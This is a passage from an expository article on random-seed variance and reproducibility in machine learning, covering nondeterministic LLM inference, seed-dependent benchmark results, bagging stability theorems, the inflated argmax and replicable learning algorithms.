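2. Each run updates its weights with its own gradient, so the weights now differ by a tiny amount as well.
3. At the next step, each run computes its gradient from slightly different weights. Depending on how the loss curves, the update can push the runs further apart, by a factor of up to 1 + αb in the notation of the last section.
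4. Over many steps this growth compounds. At 1% per step, a difference of one part in ten million becomes as large as the weights themselves after about 1,600 steps.
5. The growth levels off once the runs have settled on different solutions.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The resulting networks differed from one another about as much as networks trained with different seeds.

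### Different answers at temperature zero

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a language model's next token is chosen. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the seed has no effect and the same question should always get the same answer. In practice, answers from most online services vary even at this setting.

The usual explanation was that parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is rarely the cause when a model generates text, because the calculation usually contains no sums whose order depends on timing. The main cause is the other people using the service:

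1. A server collects requests from many users and processes them together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is.
2. The software splits long sums into blocks. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the batch size affects how it splits them.
3. Different blocks lead to different rounding, which slightly shifts the scores of the possible next tokens.
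4. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, the shift can swap them.
5. The chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so everything after it may differ.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that the same thing happens on other types of chip, so it isn't specific to graphics processors.

Thinking Machines sent a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

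The company fixed this by rewriting three of the model's basic operations, including matrix multiplication, so that they split their sums in the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. The software runs more slowly, however, because it can no longer pick the fastest split for each batch. When the company timed a job on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's article, gives a lower overhead for full determinism, about 34%. LMSYS has since built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models.

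The fix makes the service reproducible, but its answers are no more stable than before. The two birthplaces are still almost tied, so rewording the question or moving to another chip could change which one the service gives.

### Measurements across seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) made the problem widely known. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, so its random choices also affect which data it sees. Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated animal to run ten times, with identical settings but different seeds, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the two average learning curves. A researcher who had labelled one of the groups "new method" could therefore have reported an improvement when only the seeds differed.

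*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) compared the sources of variation in results across five tasks involving images, text and proteins. The largest source was how the data was split into training and test sets. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. A study that changes the seed but always uses the same split therefore misses much of the uncertainty.

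For language models, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varied the starting weights and the data order separately and together, training a 300-million-parameter model five times in each case. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to rule that out, but the results fit Summers and Dinneen's finding that almost any disturbance produces nearly the full spread. The spread is small compared with the effects that Kim and colleagues study. They estimate that averaging the predictions of ever more models would lower the loss to 3.34, while making a single model ever larger would lower it to 3.43. The single-model estimate varied by at most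 0.02 across three seeds.

How much the starting weights affect accuracy depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) changed the scale of the random starting weights in a small image classifier. With plain stochastic gradient descent and small steps, accuracy on test images ranged from about 85% down to 59%, although every version fitted its training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data did not help. With a well-tuned recipe that used larger steps and a penalty on the weights, the difference vanished and accuracy was 94.2%. The experiment varied the scale of the weights rather than the seed, so it doesn't estimate seed variance.

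Training longer doesn't steadily bring models with different seeds closer together either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At many points during training, they measured how far apart the models' probabilities for the next token were, and found four phases:

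| Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Tokens in proportion to their overall frequency | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Predictions begin to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| From 2,000 | Models make better use of long contexts | Rises slowly, faster in larger models |

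The models' predictions improved throughout training, including the phase in which they diverged from one another. The early agreement resembles that of the classifier that gives every case the majority label, because models that have learned only how common each word is make similar predictions. The smallest models disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they agreed less after training than before it.

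Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a much larger spread in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained an existing model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and recipes, they repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured and invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The error bar that papers usually report covers only the variation from the choice of test questions. Here it was ±3.4 points, and they estimated the variation from training at roughly twice that.

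Three runs of one configuration give only a rough estimate of how much the score varies with the seed. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The lowest score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary noise, because in that run the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The other targets hardly changed between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long.

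### A ranking that reversed

Companies that publish a model's weights can't stop others from training it further on harmful material. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, compared defences that make such training less effective. The score is the percentage of harmful answers after an attack, so lower is better. In one setting, an older method called RepNoise scored 15.74 and the authors' own method, BECON, scored 27.47. These results came from a single seed, so the authors added two more:

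| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| RepNoise minus BECON | −11.73 | 19.74 | 12.34 | 6.78 | 16.45 |

RepNoise did clearly better on the first seed but worse on average. The ranking by average is also uncertain, because a 95% interval for the average difference, calculated from the three differences in the last row, runs from −34 to 48.

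The three runs give stronger evidence about consistency. RepNoise's variance is about 80 times BECON's. If both methods' results followed bell curves with the same spread, a ratio this extreme would occur only about 2.5% of the time. In a second setting, the averages were almost equal, at 32.68 and 33.43, but the standard deviations were 20.06 and 0.79. A developer who can release only one model may care more about consistency than about the average.

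The choice of what to rerun also matters. Nguyen and colleagues repeated two settings, both of which BECON had lost on the first seed. The new seeds are a fair test of those two settings, and BECON won on all of them. But the settings that BECON had already won kept their single-seed scores, which may have been lucky. Rerunning only the unfavourable results biases the overall comparison towards one's own method, even if each rerun is honest. Rerunning all the settings, or a random sample of them, would avoid this.

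The last row of the table uses *paired seeds*, which means training both methods with the same seed and subtracting the scores. Anything that affects both methods equally, such as an easy test split, then cancels out. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, used pairs to test whether a language model learns better if it first trains briefly on sequences of brackets. At 3 billion parameters, the gain in average score on ten benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for three seeds, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.1. On a grammar test, the gains were −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, with an interval of −1.3 to 1.8. Three seeds were therefore enough to show a gain on the benchmarks, but far too few to show whether grammar improved.

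In the benchmark results, the paired differences varied less than half as much as they would have with unrelated runs. Pairing gave no such benefit for RepNoise and BECON. Two methods that change training in different ways can soon produce different weights, even if they start from the same ones.

How many runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference Δ relative to the standard deviation σ. To have a 90% chance of detecting Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

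n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs. For the Greek models, with σ = 4.4, this gives about 11 runs per recipe for the largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither. Confirming the average difference of 6.78 between RepNoise and BECON would take about 50 runs of each, with their two variances in place of 2σ².

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating how often one method beats the other in paired runs. If the true rate is 75%, about 29 pairs are enough to detect it reliably. They also recommend varying the split, the starting weights and the data order together, because this brings the estimate closer to the full uncertainty without extra computation. Ahmed and colleagues cite similar advice to use at least 25 runs.

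Training a model 25 times is impractical when each run costs millions. A cheaper option is to measure the spread across seeds for one configuration before interpreting any differences, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos wish they had done first. Yamaguchi and colleagues also averaged their scores over six points in the second half of each run. This removes some noise. In half of their 12 grammar comparisons, the difference in average scores had the opposite sign from the difference in final scores. But all six points in a run share the same seed, so averaging them can't replace additional runs.

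### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases if their mistakes fall on different ones. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, pairs of image classifiers with almost the same accuracy gave different labels to roughly a tenth of the test images.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) measures how much predictions can differ between models with similar accuracy. In one test, it used records of defendants in Florida to predict who would be arrested again, and searched for simple models at most one percentage point less accurate than the best one. One of these models contradicted the best model's prediction for 17% of the defendants, and for 44% of them, at least one model did. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, and a new seed would typically change fewer predictions.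 They still show that models with nearly the same accuracy can often make different predictions about the same person.

Models can also do equally well on test data but behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many such models. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not indicate which classifiers would do better on the pixelated ones.

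### When the variation is harmless

Keller Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, argues that much of the variation between runs does no harm. Suppose a share q of runs gets a particular image wrong. If mistakes on different images are independent of each other, the variance of the error rate on a test set of n images is

(average of q(1 − q)) / n

Suppose that training runs differing only in their random seed would all have the same error rate on an infinitely large test set. The differences between their measured error rates would then come from the limited size of the test set, and no seed would be better than another. Jordan found that standard image classifiers come close to this. The networks that scored highest on one half of the test images did hardly better than the rest on the other half, so a lucky seed is not worth searching for.

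Runs with nearly the same accuracy can still make different predictions. Ahmed and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 seeds and tested it on 10,000 images. The accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.14 percentage points. If q is the probability that a run classifies a given image correctly, the probability that exactly one of two runs is right is 2q(1 − q). If the mistakes are independent across images, the average of q(1 − q) is 10,000 × 0.0014², or about 0.02, so about 4% of the images, or 400, would be right in one run and wrong in the other.

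Jordan also argues that such disagreement is inevitable if the runs are *calibrated* as a group. Suppose 70% of a group of similar patients will relapse, and 70% of runs predict a relapse for each of them. A run is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and two runs disagree with the same probability. For calibrated runs on a task with two possible answers, the rate of disagreement therefore equals the error rate, and the variance in test-set accuracy between runs is half the error rate divided by the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 cases, this gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

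By the same argument, if mistakes are independent, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed the sampling error, √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of questions. This limit also applies to the harmful answers in the reversal above, which came from 699 questions. For BECON the limit is 1.65 points and the measured standard deviation was 1.66, so its variation may be only independent changes on single questions. For RepNoise the limit is about 1.8 points and the measured value was 14.84, so some of its runs really did produce a weaker defence. The Greek models also appear to exceed the limit, though there were only three runs, and the mistakes in the low-scoring run clustered in logic questions and missing answer lines.

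Jordan's conclusion and the findings on multiplicity are compatible because they have different stability targets. Jordan's concerns average accuracy on cases like those in the training data, for models whose training works reliably. D'Amour and colleagues look at average accuracy under changed conditions, and Marx and colleagues at the prediction for one person. (The features that researchers find inside a network are yet another target, which a later section covers.)

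Jordan's result is not reassuring for patients, because if a hospital retrains a calibrated binary classifier that has a 10% error rate with a new random seed, about 10% of patients will get a different prediction. Choosing the seed with the best test score won't prevent this, but averaging the predictions of models trained with many different seeds would reduce it.

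## Stabilizing a procedure by averaging

Averaging can also reduce the effect of changes in the data if the analyst trains each model on a different resample. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) called this method *bagging*, short for "bootstrap aggregating". The analyst draws many bootstrap samples, trains the same algorithm on each, and averages the predictions, or takes the most common one if they are class labels. *Subbagging* uses subsamples instead, often of half the data.

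Bagging helps most with methods whose output can jump after a small change in the data, such as decision trees. A tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives all cases in the same group the same prediction. Suppose a tree predicts an 80% risk of relapse for tumours above a cutoff and 20% for smaller ones, and the data leave it unclear whether the cutoff should be 19 or 21 mm. Replacing one training patient can then switch the prediction for a 20 mm tumour between 80% and 20%. If half of the trees fitted to resampled data use 19 mm and the rest use 21 mm, their average prediction is 50%. If replacing a patient raises the share using 19 mm to 52%, the average rises only to 51.2%.

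### A guarantee for any bounded algorithm

As Kim and Barber showed, an analyst can rarely certify an algorithm's stability by testing it. Bagging provides stability without a test. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved this for any algorithm whose predictions stay within fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. Suppose each subsample contains a share p of the n training examples, and the analyst averages over all possible subsamples. For any dataset and any new case, the share δ of training examples whose removal changes the prediction by more than ε is then at most

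1/(4(n − 1)ε²) × p/(1 − p)

With half-samples, the last factor is 1. For 10,000 training examples and ε = 0.05, the limit is 1%.

The proof uses the fact that predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. Removing an example changes the average only if subsamples with and without it tend to give different predictions, and each such difference accounts for part of that variance. With half-samples, the squared changes from removing each example in turn add up to at most about 1/4, so only about 100 examples can each change the prediction by more than 0.05, however large the dataset is.

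The theorem assumes nothing about where the data come from or how the algorithm works. If the predictions have no fixed bounds, the analyst can clip them to the range of the observed outcomes, or measure ε relative to how much the predictions vary between subsamples. Soloff and colleagues constructed an algorithm that comes within a factor of about three of the theorem's limit, so a much better guarantee would need further assumptions.

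Other papers extend the result. *Stability via resampling* (2024) covers predictions that are vectors or whole functions. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) covers the removal of several examples. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) proves a similar result for resampling variables, which random forests also do.

The guarantee allows a few training examples to have a large effect. For example, a program might predict 1 if the new case is in its training data and 0 otherwise. When it is bagged on random halves of the data, its average prediction for a training case is 0.5, which drops to 0 if that case is removed. Bagging half-samples therefore can't guarantee uniform stability at any level below 0.5, and a level of 0.5 is too weak to give a useful bound on overfitting.

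The theorem also does not guarantee accuracy. Using subsamples of 10% of the data instead of 50% lowers the limit to a ninth of its value, but each model then learns from far fewer examples. Averaging over all possible subsamples is infeasible, but with 10,000 examples, about 4,800 models are enough to guarantee that at most 2% of removals change a prediction by more than 0.1.

### How many models make the seed irrelevant

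A random seed determines which subsamples the analyst draws, so an average of too few models still depends on the seed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) gives the example of a statistician on a drug trial who has specified in advance a machine learning method that adjusts for differences between patients. The drug shows no effect. The statistician knows that the result depends on the seed, so they set a new one, find a significant effect and submit that result. Rerunning the code with the second seed gives the same number, so a reproducibility check won't expose the problem. If one seed in ten gives a significant result, a statistician who tries seven seeds will find one more often than not.

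Williams and Schuler call an algorithm *seed-stable* on a given dataset if, for each new case of interest, two runs with different seeds give predictions that differ by ε or more with probability at most δ. They proved that subbagging achieves this for k new cases if the number of models V satisfies

V ≥ ln(2k/δ)/ε² × (4v² + 2ε/3)

Here v² is the variance of a single model's prediction across random subsamples and seeds, for the case where it is largest. It can't exceed 1/4 for predictions between 0 and 1, so the analyst can always calculate a sufficient V. For one new case with ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives

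ln(20)/0.01 × (1 + 0.067) = 319.5

or 320 models. Reducing ε to 0.01 would raise this to about 30,000.

Williams and Schuler tested bagging with a small neural network and 100 simulated observations, using 1,000 seeds. Without bagging, 75% of pairs of seeds gave predictions more than 0.1 apart, but no pairs did when each prediction was an average over 320 models.

### Estimating a treatment effect

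To estimate a treatment effect, analysts often combine several models. One predicts who receives the treatment, and others predict the outcome with and without it. To avoid overfitting, they use *cross-fitting*, which means splitting the patients into blocks and making each patient's predictions with models trained on the other blocks. The seed affects the estimate through both the models and the split.

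*Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) recommends repeating the whole procedure and taking the mean or median of the estimates. *Modern Causal Inference Approaches to Improve Power for Subgroup Analysis* (2025) suggests varying the seed in steps fixed in advance, which would also restrain the trial statistician. Williams and Schuler point out that such advice leaves open how many repetitions are enough. Their own method, *adaptive cross-bagging*, decides this as it goes:

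1. Draw random subsamples, and train the models on each with a new seed, until every patient has been left out a minimum number of times.
2. For each patient, average the predictions of the models that did not train on that patient, and use these averages to estimate the treatment effect.
3. Estimate how much the result would differ if the whole procedure were repeated with other seeds and subsamples.
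4. Stop if a 1 − δ confidence interval for this difference lies between −ε and ε. Otherwise, add more subsamples, keep the existing models, and return to step 2.

They tested it with 1,000 seeds on one simulated dataset of 100 people, using random forests as the models. The target was for at most 1% of pairs of seeds to give effects more than 0.01 apart. The table shows the actual percentage. Its times for ordinary cross-fitting are for the version that averages over 80 seeds.

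| Method | One seed | Average over 80 seeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitting, 2 blocks | 90.5% | 90.4% | 11 seconds |
| Cross-fitting, 10 blocks | 79.1% | 78.3% | 1 minute |
| Cross-fitting, one person left out at a time | 31.5% | 0% | 10 minutes |
| Adaptive cross-bagging | 1.04% | – | 20 seconds |

The adaptive method needed a median of 396 subsamples. Leaving out one person at a time and averaging over 80 seeds was even more stable, but it took 30 times as long. It also falls outside the standard proof that such estimates follow a bell curve in large samples, which analysts rely on for confidence intervals.

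Plain averaging with 2 or 10 blocks did worse than expected. Averaging 80 independent runs should reduce the spread to about a ninth, which by a normal approximation would lower the percentages to about 29% and 2%. Perhaps the 80 runs shared a single split of the data, so averaging removed only the randomness of the forests. If so, averaging with 10 blocks and a new split for every run could come close to the target, with about three times as much computation as the adaptive method.

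If estimates barely changed with the random seed, the trial statistician would find it much harder to get a favorable result by trying different seeds. But if the p-value is very close to 0.05, even a tiny change in the estimate can determine whether the effect counts as significant.

### Why averages do not settle a choice

Class labels have the same problem. Suppose a bagged classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.45 for coat, 0.43 for pullover and 0.12 for shirt. If removing one training photograph changes the first two to 0.438 and 0.442, the label switches from coat to pullover even though the probabilities have barely changed.

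Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, solve this by sometimes returning more than one label. The usual rule, the *argmax*, picks the label with the highest probability. Their *inflated argmax* returns every label that a small change could put clearly in the lead. More exactly, it includes a label if some list of scores less than ε away from the actual probabilities puts that label ahead of all others by at least ε/√2. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.)

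The rule therefore returns a single label exactly when the leader is ahead by at least ε/√2, which is 0.035 for ε = 0.05. In the example, the lead is 0.02 before the removal and 0.004 after it, so the answer is "coat or pullover" both times. To go from "coat" alone to "pullover" alone, the difference between the two probabilities would have to change by at least 0.07, which requires the list of probabilities to move by at least 0.05. Soloff and colleagues proved that, for any number of labels, two lists of probabilities less than ε apart give answers with at least one label in common.

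The test of the rule used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small photographs of clothing in ten categories, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The bagged version averaged 1,000 neural networks, each trained on half the training images. Each of 500 trials removed one training image. A test image's instability was the share of trials in which its new answer had no label in common with the old one. The table gives the highest instability for any test image.

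| Method | Highest instability | Average number of labels | Correct single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.000 | 1.000 | 87.9% |
| One network, inflated argmax | 1.000 | 1.015 | 87.3% |
| Bagged networks | 0.966 | 1.000 | 89.3% |
| Bagged networks, inflated argmax | 0.000 | 1.018 | 88.6% |

Bagging and the inflated argmax together removed the instability while still giving a single label for nearly every image, though neither was enough alone. This is far better than the theory guarantees for 1,000 networks. By the paper's formula, it would take almost a million networks to guarantee that at most 5% of removals lead to contradictory answers.

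In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) tested the combination on interviews in which relatives describe a dead person's symptoms. The classifiers assigned each death one of five causes. Subbagging made unstable classifiers more stable but stable ones slightly less stable. For one simple classifier, the highest instability was 0.980 with 500 models and 0.985 with 2,500, and instability was about the same when no training data were removed. The instability therefore came from the random draw of subsamples, which can still change the prediction when two causes of death are nearly tied.

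The effect of subbagging also depended on the perturbation. For a decision tree, it raised average instability from 0.002 to 0.013 when one example was left out, but lowered it from 0.317 to 0.125 under bootstrap resampling. Adding the inflated argmax usually brought instability close to zero. The improvement was much smaller when Edelhertz and colleagues scored answers by Jaccard overlap, which counts a change from "cancer" to "cancer or infection" as half a disagreement.

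### Choosing between whole models

*Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (Adrian, Soloff and Willett, 2024) applies the same rule to choosing a model. Each candidate model takes the place of a label, and its probability is the share of resamples on which the method chose it. If three models have shares of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, the rule with a small ε returns the last two. If the shares are 1/9, 1/9 and 7/9, it returns only the third.

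One test used the graphical Lasso to estimate a network of links between 11 proteins from 759 cells. It drew 10,000 subsamples of 700 cells, then repeated the analysis with each cell left out in turn.

| Rule | Removals that led to a contradictory answer | Average number of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical Lasso, run once | 45.3% | 1 |
| Most common network | 11.2% | 1 |
| All links found in at least half of the subsamples | 1.3% | 1 |
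| Two most common networks | 0.8% | 2 |
| Inflated argmax, ε = 0.02 | 0.8% | 1.58 |

The two most common networks appeared in 9.31% and 8.54% of the subsamples. The gap of 0.0077 is below 0.02/√2 = 0.014, so the inflated argmax returned both. They differ by a single link, which a biologist could investigate in a follow-up experiment. However, more than 82% of the subsamples gave another network, so there is little reason to believe either is exactly right. Adrian and colleagues aim for a stable set, not one that contains the true model with high probability.

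Stability selection, which counts links one at a time, worked almost as well here and gave a single network. It gave about 10 contradictory answers in 759 removals, against 6 for the inflated argmax. The inflated argmax has a clearer advantage when variables are near-copies of one another. Suppose variables 1 and 2 are nearly identical, as are variables 3, 4 and 5, and the Lasso picks one from each group at random, giving six equally common models. Variables 1 and 2 each appear in half of the runs and the others in a third, so stability selection keeps nothing at a threshold of 0.6 and all five variables at 0.3. With a large enough ε, the inflated argmax returns all six models, which correctly indicates that the outcome depends on one variable from each group.

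### What averaging costs

The most obvious drawback of averaging is the computation it requires. The clothing experiment took four hours on ten processors, which was manageable because the networks were small and could be trained in parallel. Large language models require too much computation for this method.

Averaging also loses the single readable model. A doctor can follow one decision tree on a sheet of paper, but not the average of 1,000 trees. The inflated argmax keeps each selected model readable, though it may select several.

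Training on subsamples can make each model less accurate. Larger subsamples reduce this problem. For one neural network, Edelhertz and colleagues found that subsamples of 95% of the data were about as stabilizing as half-samples, although the theorem's limit on instability is 19 times as high for the larger subsamples. They also tried averaging many different decision trees that all fit the full dataset almost equally well. On home loan data, this method and subbagging both lowered average instability from 0.041 to 0.005. On simulated data designed to favour averaging these trees, subbagging lowered it from 0.275 to 0.033, while averaging the trees lowered it to 0.080. Listing all the nearly optimal models is also feasible for only a few types of model.

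Bagging does little to reduce the effect of groups of influential examples. If each model is trained on a random half of the data, only about one model in a thousand is trained without any of ten similar outliers, so at least some of them affect almost every model.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If models trained on half the data underestimate the risk for young patients by an average of five percentage points, averaging 1,000 of them will give the same underestimate. Likewise, a treatment-effect estimate that no longer depends on the random seed is still wrong if sicker patients were more likely to get the drug and the data don't record how sick they were.

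## Algorithms that return the same answer on a new sample

Averaging makes a result less sensitive to the data, but two averages from different samples still almost never match exactly. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, asked for an exact match. Two teams draw separate samples, S₁ and S₂, from the same source and run the same algorithm A with the same random bits r. The algorithm is *ρ-replicable* if, whatever the source,

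probability that A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ≥ 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.05, the teams get the same output at least 95% of the time, whether it is a number, a list of genes or a classifier. As with other kinds of stability, an algorithm that ignores its data also meets this definition.

Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that a team could publish such an algorithm and its random bits but keep the data private. Others could then check on their own data that the result did not come from a cherry-picked sample.

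Fixing the seed, as in the earlier sections, makes a program return the same result on the same data. It usually doesn't make the program return the same result on new data, because a new sample has a different average whatever the seed. A replicable algorithm uses the shared random bits to steer both teams to the same answer.

### Rounding to a shared random grid

Suppose each team asks 3,200 people a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split. The two shares of "yes" will differ by about 0.01 on average. Impagliazzo and colleagues' basic method makes the answers match:

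1. Use the shared bits to draw a random number between 0 and 0.2, and lay out a grid of cells 0.2 wide starting from there.
2. Each team calculates the share of "yes" in its own sample.
3. Each team reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its share.

The teams report different numbers only if a cell boundary falls between their shares. For shares 0.01 apart and cells 0.2 wide, this happens with probability 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. But the reported number can be up to 0.1 away from the share the team measured.

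The grid must start at a random point because any fixed grid fails for some sources. If there is always a boundary at 0.6 and the true share is 0.6, the teams' estimates fall on different sides of it about half the time, however many people they ask. The teams must also share the starting point, because their midpoints would almost never match if each team drew its own.

More data brings the two shares closer together and so makes a mismatch less likely:

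| People in each sample | Average difference between the shares | Chance of different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 3,200 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 12,800 | 0.005 | 2.5% |
| 80,000 | 0.002 | 1% |

Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that estimating a share to within τ in this way requires at least roughly 1/(τ²ρ²) observations. An ordinary estimate takes roughly 1/τ², or about 100 people when τ is 0.1. Making ρ ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as much data.

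An exact match is not very useful for a single number. If two teams measure 0.61 and 0.62 and both report 0.7, readers learn less than they would from the original numbers with confidence intervals. Exact matches are more useful for lists and classifiers, where "close" is harder to define.

Returning the same answer is also harder when the output has many parts. If a regression has ten coefficients, each rounded to its own random grid, and each differs by 0.01 between the two teams, all ten match with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) describes a better way of rounding, in which the chance of a mismatch depends on the straight-line distance between the two sets of coefficients (0.032 here) rather than the sum of the ten differences (0.1). But this method's running time grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

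### What happens without shared bits

Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) use a row of coins in *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* to show why the teams need shared bits. Suppose an algorithm without shared bits estimates a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 from 1,000 tosses, and for each coin it gives one particular answer at least two thirds of the time.

1. Line up coins whose probabilities of heads rise from 0.3 to 0.6 in steps of 0.0001.
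2. For neighbouring coins, the probability of any outcome of the 1,000 tosses differs by at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1.
3. The algorithm therefore gives the first coin's usual answer for the second coin at least 57% of the time. It gives the second coin's own usual answer at least 67% of the time. These add up to more than 100%, so they must be the same answer.
4. By the same argument, the usual answer stays the same along the whole row. But no number is within 0.1 of both 0.3 and 0.6.

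More tosses don't help, because the steps can be made smaller. When the teams share random bits, they still often disagree on some coins, but which coins depends on the bits. For any given coin, the teams usually agree under most choices of bits.

By Dixon and colleagues' result, just 11 shared bits are enough to estimate the biases of 20 coins with a 1% chance of failure. Even with shared bits, one can't generally require ρ = 0. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves that, for a common way of building prediction intervals, an exactly replicable procedure has to ignore its data.

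If the teams can't share bits, perhaps because nobody recorded them, they can instead accept any answer from a short list. An algorithm is *list replicable* with list size L if every source has a list of at most L accurate answers and the algorithm almost always returns one of them. For one coin, rounding an accurate estimate to a fixed grid achieves L = 2.

Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, proved that if the shortest possible list has L entries, the highest probability an algorithm can guarantee for any single answer is 1/L. When the task is to label d objects and any combination of labels may be correct, L equals d. With 100 objects, an accurate algorithm without shared bits therefore can't guarantee that any one classifier will appear more than 1% of the time, whereas with shared bits two teams can agree 99% of the time.

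Rounding the estimates for 20 coins separately to a fixed grid can produce 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Dixon and colleagues reduced this to 21 by arranging the cells differently, and proved that 20 is impossible. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) showed that for d coins, achieving the shortest list takes about d times as many tosses as ordinary estimation, up to logarithmic factors.

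Chase and colleagues suggest publishing the list so that others can check their results against it. But the list depends on the unknown data source, and a single run produces only one entry, so the team publishing it would have to repeat its study on many new samples to find the rest.

### Lists and classifiers

A shared random cutoff can lead two samples to the same list, just as the grid can lead them to the same number. Impagliazzo and colleagues use one to find all the values that occur in at least a certain share of a population. Suppose two teams want to list the mutations present in roughly 10% of tumours or more, and the shared bits set the cutoff between 8% and 12%. If one team finds a mutation in 10.3% of its tumours and the other in 10.4%, the cutoff falls between these values with probability 0.1/4, or 2.5%. Each further mutation near the cutoff adds to the chance that the lists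 will differ.

Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, chooses a classifier from a finite set of candidates in a similar spirit:

1. The shared bits assign a random positive number to each candidate.
2. Each team counts every candidate's errors on its own sample and turns the count into a weight. The weight is 1 for no errors and falls smoothly to 0 at a fixed limit.
3. Each team divides every candidate's random number by its weight and picks the candidate with the smallest result.

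The limit excludes inaccurate candidates. Because the weights change smoothly, two samples that give similar error counts usually lead to the same choice.

Suppose that one of M candidates makes no errors at all, and that the chosen classifier should have an error rate of at most ε, except with probability δ. Zhang proved that the number of examples needed in the worst case is, up to constant factors,

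(log M)²/(ερ²) + log(1/δ)/ε

With 1,000 candidates, ε = ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is about 48,000. With the constants from the proof, Zhang's guarantee requires 6.3 million examples. If the algorithm doesn't have to be replicable, about 100 examples are enough, because it can return any candidate that makes no errors on them.

In February 2026, Larsen and colleagues cautiously conjectured that the required sample size grows only with 1/ρ. Zhang's result rules this out in general. But if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, the first term falls to about (log M)^(3/2)/(ερ), or roughly 2,000 in the example.

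Some simple tasks have no replicable algorithm, even with shared bits. One is learning a single cutoff on a continuous scale, such as the blood pressure above which patients are at high risk. Rounding the cutoff doesn't solve this, because for any grid chosen in advance, some sources have nearly all their patients inside one cell.

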